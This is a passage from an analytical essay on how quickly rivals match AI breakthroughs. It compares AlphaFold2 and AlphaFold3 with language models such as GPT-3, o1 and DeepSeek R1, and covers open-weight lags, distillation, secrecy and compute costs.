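AlphaFold2 can't settle this, but it did have one small feedback loop. DeepMind used predictions from an early version of AlphaFold2 to train the final one, and later used AlphaFold-Multimer's predictions to train AlphaFold3. DeepMind also released AlphaFold2, so OpenFold, ESMFold and others could train on its predictions too. The loop helped followers at least as much as the leader. A company that kept its best research model for internal use would not give rivals that help, so Christiano's picture of everyone accelerating together depends on leaders continuing to sell or publish what they build.

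### Lags among language models

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, is the closest early parallel to AlphaFold2 among language models. OpenAI published the method but sold access to the model instead of releasing its weights. Outside researchers could first request the weights of a comparable model, Meta's OPT-175B, in May 2022, almost exactly two years later. Ben Cottier's 2022 report for the think tank Rethink Priorities studied how models similar to GPT-3 spread.

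BLOOM followed that July. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe how the BigScience initiative trained it on a French public supercomputer to replicate GPT-type models. However, the two-year lag overstates how long a well-funded rival needed, which was about seven months. DeepMind had trained Gopher, a model larger than GPT-3, by the end of 2020 and announced it only a year later.

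Other groups have matched later AI breakthroughs much faster. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, without publishing the method. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 with open weights. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes R1 as rivalling o1 at one-thirtieth of the cost. o1 is probably the best example of a single new idea giving one company a lead in language models, and that lead lasted less time than it took to train and publish RoseTTAFold.

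More recent estimates compare the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones:

| Published | What the test measured | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | general ability | 3 months |
| May 2026 | general ability | 4 months |
| August 2026 | cyber abilities | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |
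| October 2026 | cyber abilities | 6–7 months |

The August figure is from the UK government's AI safety institute, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and the others are from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's general estimates use an index that combines many benchmarks, on which the gap was about 7 points in 2025 and 8 in 2026. Both Semafor and Epoch AI describe open models as closing in, but Epoch AI's estimates of the general lag do not show it shrinking. The longer lags in the table come from narrower tests, so they don't show that the general lag is growing.

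Individual lags can be longer than the average. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. These scores have wide margins of error, often more than five points in one direction, so a two-point difference means little.

Catching up also seems to take less computing than leading. Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026 and scored within two points of GPT-5, which was then less than six months old. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took less than a tenth as much computing as training GPT-5. No leading American company has a clear advantage over the others, either. In spring 2026, the main models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were about two points apart.

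These lags are shorter than AlphaFold2's, even though training a language model costs far more and companies now publish much less about their methods. Language models attract enormous investment, as Christiano expected of any AI technology that mattered, and several companies were already working on similar systems before each advance. Much of the progress also comes in small steps, which are easier to match than a leap like AlphaFold2's.

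The measured lags may still understate how far behind the followers are. They are counted from a closed model's release, but its developer may have been using it for months by then. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) also argues that closed models tend to be more robust and more generally useful than open ones with similar scores. That would matter most to people who keep giving a model new kinds of problems. The early reproductions of AlphaFold3 had a similar weakness. Their average results were close to the original's, but their results on antibodies were clearly worse.

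### Training on the leader's outputs

Followers can move so fast partly because they can train their models on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. OpenFold openly took about three-quarters of its training examples from AlphaFold2's predictions. DeepMind had released the weights, and nobody regarded the training as theft.

The practice is more contentious among language models. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its outputs to develop competing models, as Tan and colleagues note. In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI said it had seen some evidence that the Chinese company had distilled its models.

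The protein models give some reason to doubt that distillation explains most of a rival's success. A smaller version of ESMFold lost little accuracy when trained without AlphaFold2's predictions, and OmegaFold, which used none, did nearly as well as ESMFold. DeepMind's description of the network helped these groups far more than its predictions did.

Distillation could contribute more to language models than it did to ESMFold. Protein researchers had some 50 years of experimental structures to learn from, so AlphaFold2's predictions added to a good supply. Developers of language models may have no comparable public source of worked solutions to difficult problems. A language model's output can also include its reasoning, from which a student model can learn how to reach an answer, while a predicted structure contains only the result. Outsiders can't tell how much more distillation contributes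 without published tests like ESMFold's, in which a developer trains with and without the leader's outputs.

A leader can make distillation harder by limiting access. AlphaFold3's server initially allowed each user ten predictions a day. At that rate, one user would need more than 3,500 years to collect the 13 million artificial examples that went into OpenFold3's second preview. The OpenFold3 team used AlphaFold2's weights instead. A company that sells a chatbot to millions of people can't impose such tight limits on everyone without losing its business.

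### What makes a lead longer or shorter

The four cases below differ in how much the leader disclosed and how soon rivals matched it. The times start from the leader's first public result.

| Leader's model | Method | Use by outsiders | Time until a rival matched it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold2 | published after 7.5 months | free, with weights | 15.5 months |
| AlphaFold3 | published at once, code withheld for six months | restricted | about two years on antibodies |
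| Isomorphic's IsoDDE | secret | none | unknown |
| OpenAI's o1 | secret | open to paying customers | about four months |

Keeping the method secret is evidently not enough by itself to protect a lead. OpenAI explained little about how it had trained o1, but selling the model showed competitors that the approach worked and let them study how the model behaved. Isomorphic hides both the method and the model, which should protect it better. But it then has to earn money from drugs and partnerships, because selling general access to the model would give up part of that protection.

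High computing costs reduce the number of possible rivals but do little to slow those that can pay. Retraining AlphaFold2 cost roughly as much as a university laboratory could raise, so many groups could compete. Only large companies and well-funded start-ups can afford to train a leading language model, but there are still enough of them to keep lags to a few months. Those lags could grow if money runs short. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* describes the race as largely one of economic staying power and predicts that Chinese open-weight laboratories will have trouble with funding as soon as late 2026. The effect on their models would show three to nine months later.

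Physical products may be harder to copy than trained networks. In the 2021 conversation, Christiano predicted that the chipmaker Nvidia could not keep charging prices he estimated at ten times its costs, because competitors such as Google were catching up quickly. He expected its shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. Nvidia instead became the most valuable company in the world. A rival needs good designs, scarce manufacturing capacity and software that customers will switch to, none of which it can get from a paper.

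Private data could work in a similar way. It gave nobody an advantage with AlphaFold2, because everyone trained on the same public structures. Tan and colleagues argue that companies with popular closed models gain a compounding advantage, because they can learn from users' requests and corrections and don't share that data. Drug companies' unpublished structures may have the same effect on models like IsoDDE. If so, a rival could know the leader's full method and still not match its results.

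Public benchmarks help rivals catch up faster. CASP showed the whole field on one day how far ahead DeepMind was, and other groups could test their own models on its old targets. CAMEO let them check their progress within weeks. Without such tests, rivals may not notice that they are behind, and customers and governments can't tell when those rivals have caught up. But developers also tune their models to widely used tests, so the gap on a well-known benchmark may close before the gap in practical work does.
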